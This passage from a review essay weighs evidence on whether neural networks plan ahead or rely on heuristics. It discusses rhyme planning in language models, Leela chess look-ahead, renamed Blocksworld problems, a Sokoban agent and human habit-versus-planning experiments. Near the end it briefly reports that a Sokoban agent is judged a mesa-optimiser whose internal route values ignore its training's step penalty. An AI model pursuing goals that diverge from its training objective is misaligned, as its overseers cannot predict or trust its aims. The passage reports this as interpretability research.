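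They traced the move to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Sending the altered last word's influence through only those heads redirected 57 percent of lines, about 90 percent of the full effect of 63 percent. No single head had a measurable effect, and randomly chosen sets of heads had none. These figures come from five pairs of poems, and the 63 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 78 percent.

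The high numbers for the last word do little to distinguish planning from improvisation, because patching "fright" with "fear" is close to changing the text of the poem. A model that improvises until it reaches the rhyme, and only then attends to the first line, would also use the new sound.

The line break has no sound of its own, so a model that relies on it to rhyme must have stored information about the rhyme there. But Ma and Rui counted any line with the new rhyme as a success and didn't test whether the line's earlier words led up to that rhyme. Gemma-3-27B might have stored only "something that rhymes with fear", whereas Haiku had features for particular words.

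### Taking the first line away

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and measured the preparation directly. They steered each model from one rhyme to another with a vector that needs no transcoder:

v = 1.5 × (average activations for the new rhyme − average activations for the old one)

They took the averages over 85 first lines for each rhyme and added the vector at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The result for Gemma3 27B agrees with Ma and Rui's.

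To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, deleted the last word of each, and removed the first line. The model then had to complete the second line with nothing in the prompt to show that it was part of a rhyme. For example, the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to follow a line ending in "brick". If it had chosen the earlier words to lead up to "trick", then it should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than expected by chance.

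It did so more often than chance in all 23 models. The subject of the poem could explain part of this, because a first line about a king makes "ring" a likely word for reasons other than its sound. The steered lines help to answer that objection, because their first line suited the old rhyme, yet in most models the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original did without steering. The control isn't perfect, since the vector might carry some meaning as well as sound, and words such as "light" and "night" have related meanings.

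These results seem to contradict the lack of strong backward planning in Qwen-3, but the two tests differ in what else could influence the last word. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and, in their main comparison, kept the edit on. Either could affect the last word strongly enough to hide a small contribution from the words just before it. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test should detect much weaker preparation. Most likely, many models prepare slightly for a rhyme while they write but still depend on the first line to find it.

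Maar and colleagues' closer analysis of Gemma2 9B is consistent with this. Two attention heads account for 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the choice of words only towards the end of the second line.

### Where the line break does nothing

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the clearest negative results, from tests of four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin used publicly available cross-layer transcoders to repeat the "green" experiment as closely as possible. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word, adding a feature for a new word worked almost only at the prompt's final position. Even there, only two of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme showed a large enough rise in the new word's probability to affect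 what the model wrote.

Jacopin then stopped the prompt at the line break, so the model had to write the whole last line of a four-line poem. The edit mainly changed the start of the line, not the end as intended. With "around" added, Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with that word. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended in the poem's original rhyme. In Haiku, the same kind of edit had changed the ending.

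This test also shows that a success measure can mislead. Jacopin had planned to count any line that ended in the new rhyme group. That count rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of those lines repeated the added word. When lines with the added word before the end were excluded, the count instead fell from 20 to 4.

A final experiment did not use transcoders. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and replaced all of one poem's activations at the next line break with the other's. The rhyme moved in 11 of 1,260 lines with the edit and 4 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The activations at the line break differed between the poems, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but Gemma hardly used it for the rhyme.

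Gemma 2 2B rhymes poorly, which limits how large an effect the test could show. Without any edit, it matched the rhyme in only 357 of the 1,260 lines, or 28 percent. Even a perfect transfer of the plan would probably have redirected only about 28 percent of lines, so we shouldn't compare the result with Haiku's 70 percent. But an effect that size would still have been easy to distinguish from the 0.9 percent Jacopin observed.

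### Size, missing features or improvisation

Model size explains part of the disagreement. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, both kinds of planning improved with scale, and forward planning improved first. They suggest that models learn to plan backward only after they have learned easier ways to predict text, because the preparation it takes differs from one kind of sentence to another. In the Gemma-3 family, the line break matters in the 27-billion-parameter model but not in the 12-billion-parameter one.

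Size alone can't explain the difference, since Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model barely use the line break, while the much smaller Gemma2 9B does. Something about the Gemma models' design or training must also matter, but none of these studies identifies what it is.

Missing features are a good explanation for some negative results but not others. They could explain why Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word in some poems, and why the words Jacopin added came out immediately. Jacopin searched for features that push the model towards a given word, and that search may pick up features for saying the word now rather than storing it for later. But patching copies everything at a position, whether or not a transcoder can describe it, and it found almost nothing at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-32B or Llama-3 70B.

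Improvisation is the remaining explanation, and it seems to be the best one for rhymes in the two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Nainani and colleagues' feature analysis and Jacopin's patching both support this, although both looked for a fairly strong plan. Jacopin, more cautiously, claims only to have failed to recover a plan at the line break, not to have ruled one out.

Improvisation is harder to establish for the larger Qwen and Llama models. A model could form its plan from the last word of the first line without ever copying the plan to the line break. It could also draw on that word again at each step, which would slightly affect its choices. The regeneration test suggests that something like this happens, but it can't show whether the model has chosen a particular word or only has a general preference for a sound.

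### From one planned word to unified planning

Haiku's "rabbit" is a plan representation by the definition used here, because it encodes an intended output and affects the words the model writes before it. This counts against the simplest heuristic ensemble, in which every rule scores the next word and none represents a later one.

Unified planning also requires a model to generate candidate sequences and compare their consequences. "Rabbit" and "habit" are candidate endings, but none of these studies shows that Haiku worked out a line for each and chose the better one. Haiku could have picked "rabbit" through a learned association between carrots, rabbits and the sound of "grab it", and a second learned rule could then have favoured a simile as a way to reach it. In the edits with "green", the model wrote a whole line towards a word that doesn't rhyme with "light", which suggests that any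 evaluation is weak. But a strong enough edit might override a check that normally works.

The evidence on reuse is even less favourable to unified planning. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions, even though steering at the question mark can change both the answer and the "a" or "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets in Qwen-3. They describe the models' planning abilities as "piecemeal", with common and useful cases learned separately.

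A better test of evaluation would use a word that fits the current line but makes later lines hard to rhyme. In a limerick, the second and fifth lines must rhyme with the first, so a first line that ends in "wolf" leaves the poet almost no options. Researchers could ask for a limerick and an unrhymed poem about a wolf, then compare the features for possible end words before the model writes the first line. If the model considers what each ending would require of later lines, the features for "wolf" should be weaker than those for a word with more rhymes when it writes the limerick, but not when it writes the unrhymed poem. The test would need many such words, preferably ones that poets seldom discuss, because a model could easily have learned a rule about a well-known example like "orange".

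## What mistakes would each kind of system make?

A system's mistakes can also help show whether it plans. A planner should go wrong mainly on problems that require a lot of looking ahead, while a heuristic ensemble should go wrong mainly on problems that look unlike its training examples, or that look like an example with a different answer.

### Two error profiles

Suppose a planner has to look d moves ahead to solve a problem, and each step fails with probability ε, perhaps because the planner loses track of a piece. If the failures are independent, it succeeds with probability

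(1 − ε)^d

With ε at 0.05, success falls from 0.90 at depth 2 to 0.81 at depth 4 and 0.66 at depth 8.

A planner may also have a fixed depth limit. If it never looks more than six moves ahead and the flaw in a tempting move appears on the seventh, it will choose that move however well it checked the first six. Its success rate should therefore drop suddenly on problems that require looking seven moves ahead. Most of these failures should come just beyond the limit, because long problems are usually rarer than short ones. If each extra move halves the number of problems, and the planner fails everything beyond six moves, half of its failures beyond the limit will be on seven-move problems.

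An ensemble's accuracy depends on how well its rules cover the situation. It can handle an eight-move combination as easily as a two-move one if it has a rule for the whole pattern. But it may fail a two-move problem when an important detail was rare in training, or when a feature that usually accompanies a good move appears with a bad one.

A planner that has found a forced win should be almost certain of winning, even if it is far behind in pieces, whereas an ensemble's estimate of its chances should still depend on general features of the position. A planner that has understood the rules of a problem should also do equally well if someone renames the objects and actions, since the consequences stay the same.

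The prediction about depth is hard to test because long problems also tend to be unfamiliar. The invented success rates below show how this overlap can mislead.

| Problem | Planner | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 moves, familiar | 90% | 95% |
| 2 moves, unfamiliar | 90% | 50% |
| 8 moves, familiar | 66% | 95% |
| 8 moves, unfamiliar | 66% | 50% |

In an ordinary collection, most problems are either short and of a common kind or long and of a rare kind (the first and last rows). Both systems would then seem to struggle with depth, the ensemble more so. Only the two middle rows distinguish the systems, so a good test needs short problems of a rare kind and long problems of a common kind.

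### The objection that Leela recognises patterns

A pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, p.b., objected to the post that presented Jenner and colleagues' chess results. p.b. suspected that Leela had learned to recognise multi-move patterns and didn't look ahead at all.

Leela could have learned that the knight sacrifice on g6 described earlier is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Early in training, it would sometimes play the sacrifice when it doesn't work. It would then learn the exceptions one by one, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can retreat to h6 and block the check.

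A network like this needs information about h4, because the pattern holds only if the rook can safely go there. Patching that square would therefore spoil its choice of move, just as it would for a network that looks ahead. The two networks should make different mistakes. If no training game had included the bishop's block, the pattern-recogniser would sacrifice its knight for nothing, whereas a planner would follow the line, find the block and reject the sacrifice.

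Jenner replied that the two possibilities lie on a spectrum. A network could learn the pattern for those exact squares, or for their mirror image as well, or it could learn that the pawn on h7 can't safely recapture on g6 whatever piece lands there. With enough generalizations like these, pattern recognition turns into a general procedure. A system at the far end of the spectrum would make errors that depend only on something like the depth of the problem and the number of options at each move. Jenner doesn't expect to find such a system, and says humans don't work that way either. He guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

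p.b. didn't accept that broader patterns add up to look-ahead. A network might have general machinery for working out where a bishop can go and still not use it to reject the sacrifice, if training never connected the two. This seems right as a point about what to test. The important question is whether Leela handles a combination of familiar parts that it has never seen together.

### A test on composed chess problems

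Later in 2024, p.b. tested Leela on chess compositions, positions invented as puzzles. They differ from positions in ordinary games, and their composers usually try to make the first move hard to guess. The test used Leela's second output, its estimate of the chances of a win, draw or loss. If Leela chooses the first move of a checkmate because it has calculated the mate, it should also predict a win.

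p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Removing those with invented rules and checking the solutions with the engine Stockfish left 54,424, all with White to move and win. In many of these, White is winning easily and the difficulty lies in finding the fastest mate, which Leela never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

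Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, the opposite of what the depth formula predicts. Its average predicted chance of winning was about 40 percent for the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and about 30 percent for those it missed. In the solved problems, the predicted chance depended heavily on material, the total value of each side's pieces. It fell to zero when White was too far behind, even though White had a forced win and Leela had just chosen the move that starts it.

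We can use these averages to estimate roughly how often Leela detected the mate. Suppose it gave White a 100 percent chance of winning when it detected the mate and a 30 percent chance otherwise. If x is the share of solved problems in which it detected the mate, then x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.4, so x is 1/7, or about 14 percent. The true share may be lower, because p.b. found no big difference between the distributions of predicted chances for solved and unsolved problems. It could be higher if Leela's choice of move depends on information that its estimate of the result doesn't fully use.

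The finding about depth is weaker evidence. p.b. suggests that short mates have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to do something clever with. If so, depth and surprise varied together, so the test can't separate their effects.

Jenner replied that these problems are probably so hard that Leela often fails to work out the solution. It may get the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural for reasons unrelated to the mate. His own team had filtered its puzzles to avoid this. He also thought p.b. went too far in ruling out that deliberate calculation accounts for a substantial part of Leela's strength, though he found it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part.

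p.b. conceded that the results would also fit a mixture, in which pattern recognition does most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Both allow that Leela solved most of these compositions without seeing the mate.

Still, Jenner's reply doesn't fully defend unified planning. A mate in two takes only three moves, counting both players, and Cruz found signs that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead in Lichess puzzles. If Leela often fails to find a three-move mate in a composition, the success of its look-ahead must depend on more than the number of moves. Either the look-ahead works mainly in familiar kinds of position, or it never includes the surprising first move.

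### Which data would decide it

A simple way to reduce the role of luck is to require the whole solution instead of only the first move. If Leela guessed right half the time at each turn, it would get three moves in a row right only one time in eight. Some luck would remain, since the later moves may be easier with the mate closer.

Researchers could also repeat the test on Jenner and colleagues' filtered puzzles, where look-ahead seems most likely. If Leela looks ahead to where a combination leads, its predicted chance of winning should be much higher in the puzzle than in the altered copy where the same combination fails. A prediction that barely changed would count heavily against look-ahead. p.b. had considered filtering the compositions with a weaker network, but expected critics to object that this would select puzzles that are hard for such networks.

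Even a large change in confidence wouldn't show how Leela had recognised the win. To test this, p.b. proposed training a network on two tasks, choosing the best move and judging whether a position contains a forced mate. Researchers would remove every example of one tactical pattern from the training data for the second task but keep them in the first. A network that looks ahead could still find the mate by following its own best moves. A pattern-recogniser would never have learned to connect that pattern with a forced mate, and p.b. expected it to fail almost completely.

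Jenner expected the network to succeed if the removed pattern was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one, such as every back-rank mate. He also thought success would be more likely if the two tasks shared most of the network's computation. Either general pattern recognition or look-ahead could explain success on a narrow pattern, so removing a broad one would be a better test.

p.b. also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to checkmate one of them. Knowledge of good competitive moves is little use there, but an ability to follow sequences of moves should carry over. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition. A faster start alone would therefore not decide the matter.

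### Mistakes that come from the training set-up

Some errors look like a failure to plan but have a different cause. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, an engine that searches. Their largest network fully solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 Lichess puzzles without explicit search.

In winning positions, this network sometimes plays almost at random instead of finishing the game. In one example, a smaller version had a mate in three but played a move that led to a mate in five. It might then switch to another winning idea on the next turn and risk a draw or a later blunder. Even a perfect planner would have no reason to prefer the faster mate if it used the values in the training data, where every forced mate had a 100 percent chance of winning. So this behaviour doesn't by itself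 show that the network lacks a plan.

The networks also can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Their input describes the current board but not the earlier ones, so planning couldn't reveal the repetition. Before treating an error as evidence against either account, researchers have to check that the system had the information and the incentive to avoid it.

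Varying the number of layers is a more useful test. If a network looks ahead by passing information from layer to layer, extra layers should act like extra passes and help most on long puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5 percent with 8 layers, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. These overall scores suggest that extra layers stop helping fairly early, but sorting the errors by solution length would be needed to show whether the unsolved puzzles were the long ones.

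### How human planners go wrong

People can plan, so their mistakes give some idea of what a real planner's errors look like. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that measured these mistakes.

Some results match the simple depth profile. In one task, people watched a lattice of disks scroll down a touchscreen and traced the path with the largest total reward. Their behaviour suggested that they planned several steps ahead. When the task became demanding, they preferred to plan fewer steps ahead or update their plans less often, rather than calculate less precisely.

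But human planners also prune, dropping a line of action as soon as it looks bad. In another task, where the best route required a large loss before a larger gain, people considered several branches but eliminated the unpromising ones. A planner that prunes this way can miss even a very short solution if the first step looks bad.

Pruning is another possible explanation for p.b.'s finding about depth. If Leela examined only moves that looked promising, it could miss a mate in two that begins with a strange move and find a longer mate that begins with a natural one. So the result counts against a planner that considers every move, but not clearly against one that prunes. Pruning less easily explains the low confidence in solved problems, because a planner that had followed the right line to mate would have evaluated the position as winning.

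The evaluation rule can cause similar trouble. The most detailed model that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe plays a game where the goal is to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The model scores positions with a weighted sum of board features and extends the most promising line first. Before each move, it randomly ignores some features, as a distracted person might, which leads to human-like mistakes. When researchers fitted the model to individual players, experts searched deeper than novices and ignored fewer features.

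We can't tell a planner from a heuristic ensemble by the kind of error alone, because a planner with a poor evaluation rule can make the mistakes we would expect from an ensemble. It might correctly work out where a move leads and then misjudge the resulting position because of a superficial feature.

Interfering with the search may be a better test. In some chess experiments, players had to move under time pressure or while counting backwards, and this hurt experts' play more than novices'. We would expect this result if experts rely more on search than novices do and the interference leaves their knowledge of patterns intact. Varying a DRC agent's thinking time is a similar intervention, and extra time helped the agent most on levels with longer solutions.

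The evidence from human chess players is mixed. Some studies found no difference in search between experts and novices, and many psychologists attribute expert strength mainly to pattern recognition. One intermediate proposal is that search explains the progress from novice to expert, and pattern recognition explains the progress from expert to grandmaster.

### Renaming the blocks

Language models read the rules of a problem in words, so renaming its terms is an easy way to change how familiar the problem looks without changing its depth. Renaming isn't useful with Leela, which receives its pieces in a fixed format.

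The usual example is Blocksworld, where the goal is to rearrange stacks of blocks. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top. PlanBench, a 2023 collection of planning tests for language models, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. There, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block on top of another "craves" it. Every solution to the original problem still works once it is translated into the new words.

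*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) recounts tests from 2024 in which ordinary language models fell to almost zero accuracy on the disguised problems, while the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, kept about 20 to 30 percent. In the paper's own tests on 300 four-block puzzles, renaming cut accuracy from 92 to 18 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 96 to 35 percent for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

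Newer models have largely closed this gap. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), tested models on 360 new problems from eight planning domains. Many were much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The renamed versions used a random string for every name.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
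|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

PlanBench is now too easy to reveal much about the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without added planning tools, averaged 97 percent on four PlanBench datasets, two of them disguised. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 percent.

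A model might still solve the renamed problems by recognising the originals. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone, but it never identified the other four. The number of problems it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the rest, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success. The changes within single domains are less reliable, since each model had only one attempt per problem and Gemini solved four more Transport problems with random names than with ordinary ones.

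### What a drop after renaming means

We would expect renaming to reduce accuracy if a system uses rules tied to familiar words. But strange names might also make it harder for a planner to understand the actions, which it has to do before it can predict their consequences.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found evidence of this kind of interference in QwQ-32B. Its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent across 15 sets of replacement words. Accuracy was lowest when the new words suggested a coherent but wrong story, such as planting and harvesting or a court case, and higher when the words were unrelated. With random strings, the model often identified the problem as Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 15,000 to 20,000.

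As the model reasoned, its representations of each renamed action became more similar across the different sets of names. Adding the later representations early in the reasoning raised accuracy to as much as 43 percent, so some of the errors came from poor representations of what the actions did. The base model's representations changed in a similar way when it was given the same reasoning, which suggests that reasoning training doesn't create the ability to adapt them.

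*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, by Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), controlled for depth by giving Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the names replaced. Success fell from 67.5 percent with the original names to 40 percent with all of them replaced, though the 95 percent confidence intervals were wide (52 to 80 and 26 to 55). The extra errors were malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. The shortest solutions stayed the same, so added depth can't explain the drop.

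Varying the length of the problems as well would help separate a confused planner from an ensemble. If renaming raised a planner's error rate per step from 0.05 to 0.10, its success rate would fall from 0.90 to 0.81 on two-move problems, but from 0.66 to 0.43 on eight-move problems. If renaming removed the cues that an ensemble needs to recognise a type of problem, its success rate should fall about equally on short and long problems of that type. An ensemble that chose each move separately could still make more errors on longer problems, so this comparison would need the same control for familiarity as the others.

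Good performance after renaming is limited evidence of unified planning, because heuristics could also carry over to new wording, as in arithmetic. A reasoning model's score measures the model together with the text it writes.

Long solutions don't show which kind of system produced them either, because a long plan may require little look-ahead. Corrêa and colleagues found valid plans of more than 200 steps. A system would need an error rate below 0.35 percent per step to finish 200 independent steps without an error half the time. But in Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This recipe works for any number of blocks without comparing alternative sequences, so tests of how far a system looks ahead need problems with no such recipe.

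### Do planning errors rise and fall together?

If a model used one process for all its planning, improving that process might reduce many kinds of planning error at once. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in models' answers to 1,040 questions about planning problems. They tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning.

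Researchers compared statistical models in which success depended on one ability or on several. The model that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities, and it multiplied two separate chances to get the chance of a correct answer. For example, if a language model has a 90 percent chance of handling the first part of a question and a 30 percent chance of handling the second, it answers correctly 27 percent of the time. Perfecting the first part would raise this only to 30 percent.

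The first ability concerns single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second concerns what can happen over many steps, such as whether a situation is reachable at all or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. Larger models and written reasoning improved the single-step ability but barely affected the many-step one. When given files for recording unexplored states and dead ends, seven of the eight models that could use them were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning.

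This counts against the idea that these models have one general planning ability that grows with scale. It is less direct evidence about how they find plans. Showing that a situation is unreachable means ruling out every possible sequence of actions, while solving a planning problem takes only one sequence that works. So a model could be a competent planner and still fail many of the questions that Huang and colleagues used to measure the second ability.

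## What if a planner and heuristics work in the same network?

A network could contain both a planner and heuristics that sometimes favor different answers. It could also contain a planner made of simple rules, or store the results of planning that happened during training. The tests so far can mislead in each of these cases because they treat unified planning and a heuristic ensemble as rival explanations of the same network.

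### Leela's favourite move at every layer

Sandmann and colleagues found the clearest case of competition. They used the logit lens, which shows what a network would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. To get move probabilities at every layer, they set the outputs of Leela's later layers to zero, kept those layers' rescaling steps, and passed the activations for all 64 squares to the part of the network that chooses moves.

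The early layers' answers are weak but not random. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 for the bare input to 993 at layer 5, then hardly changed until layer 10. The last three layers account for about 60 percent of the total gain and bring the rating to 2,268. In one puzzle, where a knight sacrifice leads to mate by a rook, queen moves ranked highest at the input and captures ranked highest in the first layers. The sacrifice was briefly the top move at layer 6, fell behind a queen check and later a quiet rook move, and ended with a probability of 88 percent.

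In other puzzles, which the team calls "forgotten puzzles", the right move ranks first at some layer but not at the last one. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the team found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves once it was given the right moves up to that point, so Leela can finish these combinations even though it doesn't start them.

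The solution includes a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6 percent. Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent of the puzzles.

Leela's other output is an estimate of the game's result. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, this estimate gave the player a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela chose. Leela made these estimates one move past the original position, so they don't show that it had detected the win there. But trying both moves and comparing the estimates would have corrected nearly all of these errors.

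### Was look-ahead working in the forgotten puzzles?

A middle layer might pick the right move only because it favours checks and captures, which are often right in puzzles. To test whether look-ahead contributed, Sandmann and colleagues ran Jenner and colleagues' three experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

The results were similar in puzzles the network missed. Patching the destination of the player's second move (the third move of the line) again had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the single "backward" weight in head L12H12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In 61.6 percent, it lowered them more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it cut the right move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Probes found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

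A further test connects look-ahead more directly to the answer that Leela abandoned. The team took forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still led at the second-to-last layer. When they zeroed the one weight, the right move lost its lead in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, a large effect for one of 4,096 weights in one of 360 heads. In the other 70 percent, other heads may have carried the same information, or heuristics may have been enough to keep the move ahead. Look-ahead evidently works in forgotten puzzles, but we can't be sure that it found the answer in every one.

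In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the right move still leads after the last layer's attention step and is overridden only in the feed-forward step that follows.

### Steering against safe play

To find out what changes in the late layers, the team measured how each layer's favoured moves would affect features such as the safety of the king. They took the features from hand-written formulas in an old version of the engine Stockfish. For a feature c, a layer's preference is

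Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The team then used positions from ordinary games to look for a direction in Leela's activations that strengthens its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction at layer 13 raised the solve rate on 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. The same edit recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Edits along random directions did much worse.

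This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the override. But the winning move in a puzzle is usually aggressive, so a push toward aggression should help even where Leela hasn't looked ahead. In the general collection, Leela solved 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles with the edit, and also 34.4 percent of those it hadn't solved at any layer. The gap suggests that the edit often restores an answer Leela had already found, though it must also do something else. The edit led to 519 new successes, but it also made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

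Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the fault lay in the search whose choices Leela trains to imitate. They ran that search on each forgotten puzzle, and on average it spent 93.1 percent of its visits on the right move. Training would therefore have favoured that move if the position had come up, but the researchers think such positions most likely never did. Leela seems to apply caution that is sensible in most games to rare positions where it is wrong.

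A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a network lacks planning. Some of the chess compositions that Leela missed in p.b.'s test may also be forgotten puzzles, although this wouldn't readily explain why Leela predicted so few wins in the ones it solved. Before using an error as evidence against planning, researchers should check whether an earlier layer ranked the right answer first.

A planning mechanism also doesn't have to control behaviour. Leela has a look-ahead mechanism, but it fails to play a mate in two in about 2,000 of the forgotten puzzles.

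### Planning made of simple rules

The two accounts are harder to separate if the planner consists of simple rules. Some neural network researchers defend a "heuristics hypothesis", the view that everything a network computes breaks down into small, simple functions learned from training data. Functions in one layer pass their results to functions in the next, and a long enough chain could carry out a search, so on this view finding a search inside a network is not evidence against heuristics.

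In this form, the hypothesis fits every possible network, because any computation can be broken into simple steps. We can understand every logic gate in a computer and still know almost nothing about the program it is running. The hypothesis is testable only if it sets limits, for example that each function depends on no more than five others or serves no more than five purposes across all inputs.

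It also uses "heuristic" more broadly than we do here. A rule that lowers the score of pushes toward an empty corner is a heuristic in our narrower sense, because it scores an action from the current board. A function that marks the square a box would reach after a push is just as simple, but we don't count it as a heuristic because it predicts a consequence of the action.

In the DRC agent, local rules combine to search for a route from both ends. Each of the kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues found in its recurrent layers covers a three-by-three patch of squares, so none covers a whole route at once, but together they build, erase and choose between routes. The agent can therefore be described as a collection of local rules or as a search, depending on whether we are describing its weights or what they do together.

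Calling this process unified planning helps to predict how the agent will generalise. Suppose the agent has to walk from one corner of an empty eight-by-eight room to the opposite corner. Each of the shortest routes has seven moves across and seven down, in any order, so there are 3,432 of them. An agent with a separate rule for each route would need thousands of rules for this pair of squares alone, and would fail wherever training had left a gap. A few rules for extending, turning and erasing cover all of these routes, as well as routes in rooms that the agent has never seen. Strengthening existing weights could therefore get the agent through a forty-by-forty level.

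The planning description also helps predict what an intervention will do. The DRC agent has four channels that supply only the next action, and editing them produced the intended move 99.7 percent of the time. Edits to the box-route channels worked less often, at 86.3 percent, but should have wider effects, because other kernels extend those routes and compute where the agent must stand. Describing the agent as a flat list of rules would give no reason to expect this difference.

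Researchers could test both predictions at once by adding a new kind of obstacle. They could briefly train the agent on tiny levels with patches of mud that boxes can't cross, then try it on large levels with several boxes. If one planner handles every level, it only has to learn that mud blocks a route, and should then plan around mud everywhere. If the agent has separate rules for corridors, open rooms and crossings, it should have to learn about mud separately for each.

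The planning description can also show where the agent's aims differ from its training objective. Training penalises every step, but the route channels don't record this penalty, which is why the agent could choose the longer of two inserted routes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Their conclusion depends on treating a route's strength as a measure of its value, and they acknowledge that this strength differs from an ordinary value estimate in several ways.

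### Habits that look like planning

A system can also behave like a planner by reusing the results of earlier learning. Psychologists have studied this problem with the two-step task. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) used the task to separate planning from habit in 17 people.

On each of 201 trials, a participant chose between two options, A and B. Option A usually led to state a and option B to state b, but 30 percent of the time each led to the other state. The participant then made a second choice, which sometimes paid money. The chances of payment changed slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

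The informative trials are those in which A unexpectedly leads to b and the participant wins. A habit learner repeats A, because a reward followed it. A planner works out that B is the better way back to b. Suppose both states were worth 0.5 and the win raises b to 0.7. Then

- A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
- B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

and the planner switches to B. So a planner's response to a reward should depend on whether the transition was common or rare, and a habit learner's shouldn't.

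People showed both patterns. Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which the value of each first choice is

w · (value from planning) + (1 − w) · (value from habit)

and found a median w of 0.39. For the middle half of the participants, w lay between 0.29 and 0.59.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed in simulations that habits can also produce the planning pattern. The simulations used a simpler version of the task with no second choice. One state gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials.

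The first imitator learns only what to do after each of four events. After a reward in state a or a failure in state b, it chooses A. After a reward in state b or a failure in state a, it chooses B. These rules never predict where an action leads, but they make the learner switch after a rare transition and a reward, as a planner would. Only the last trial affects the imitator's choice, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier trials, so looking further back can tell them apart.

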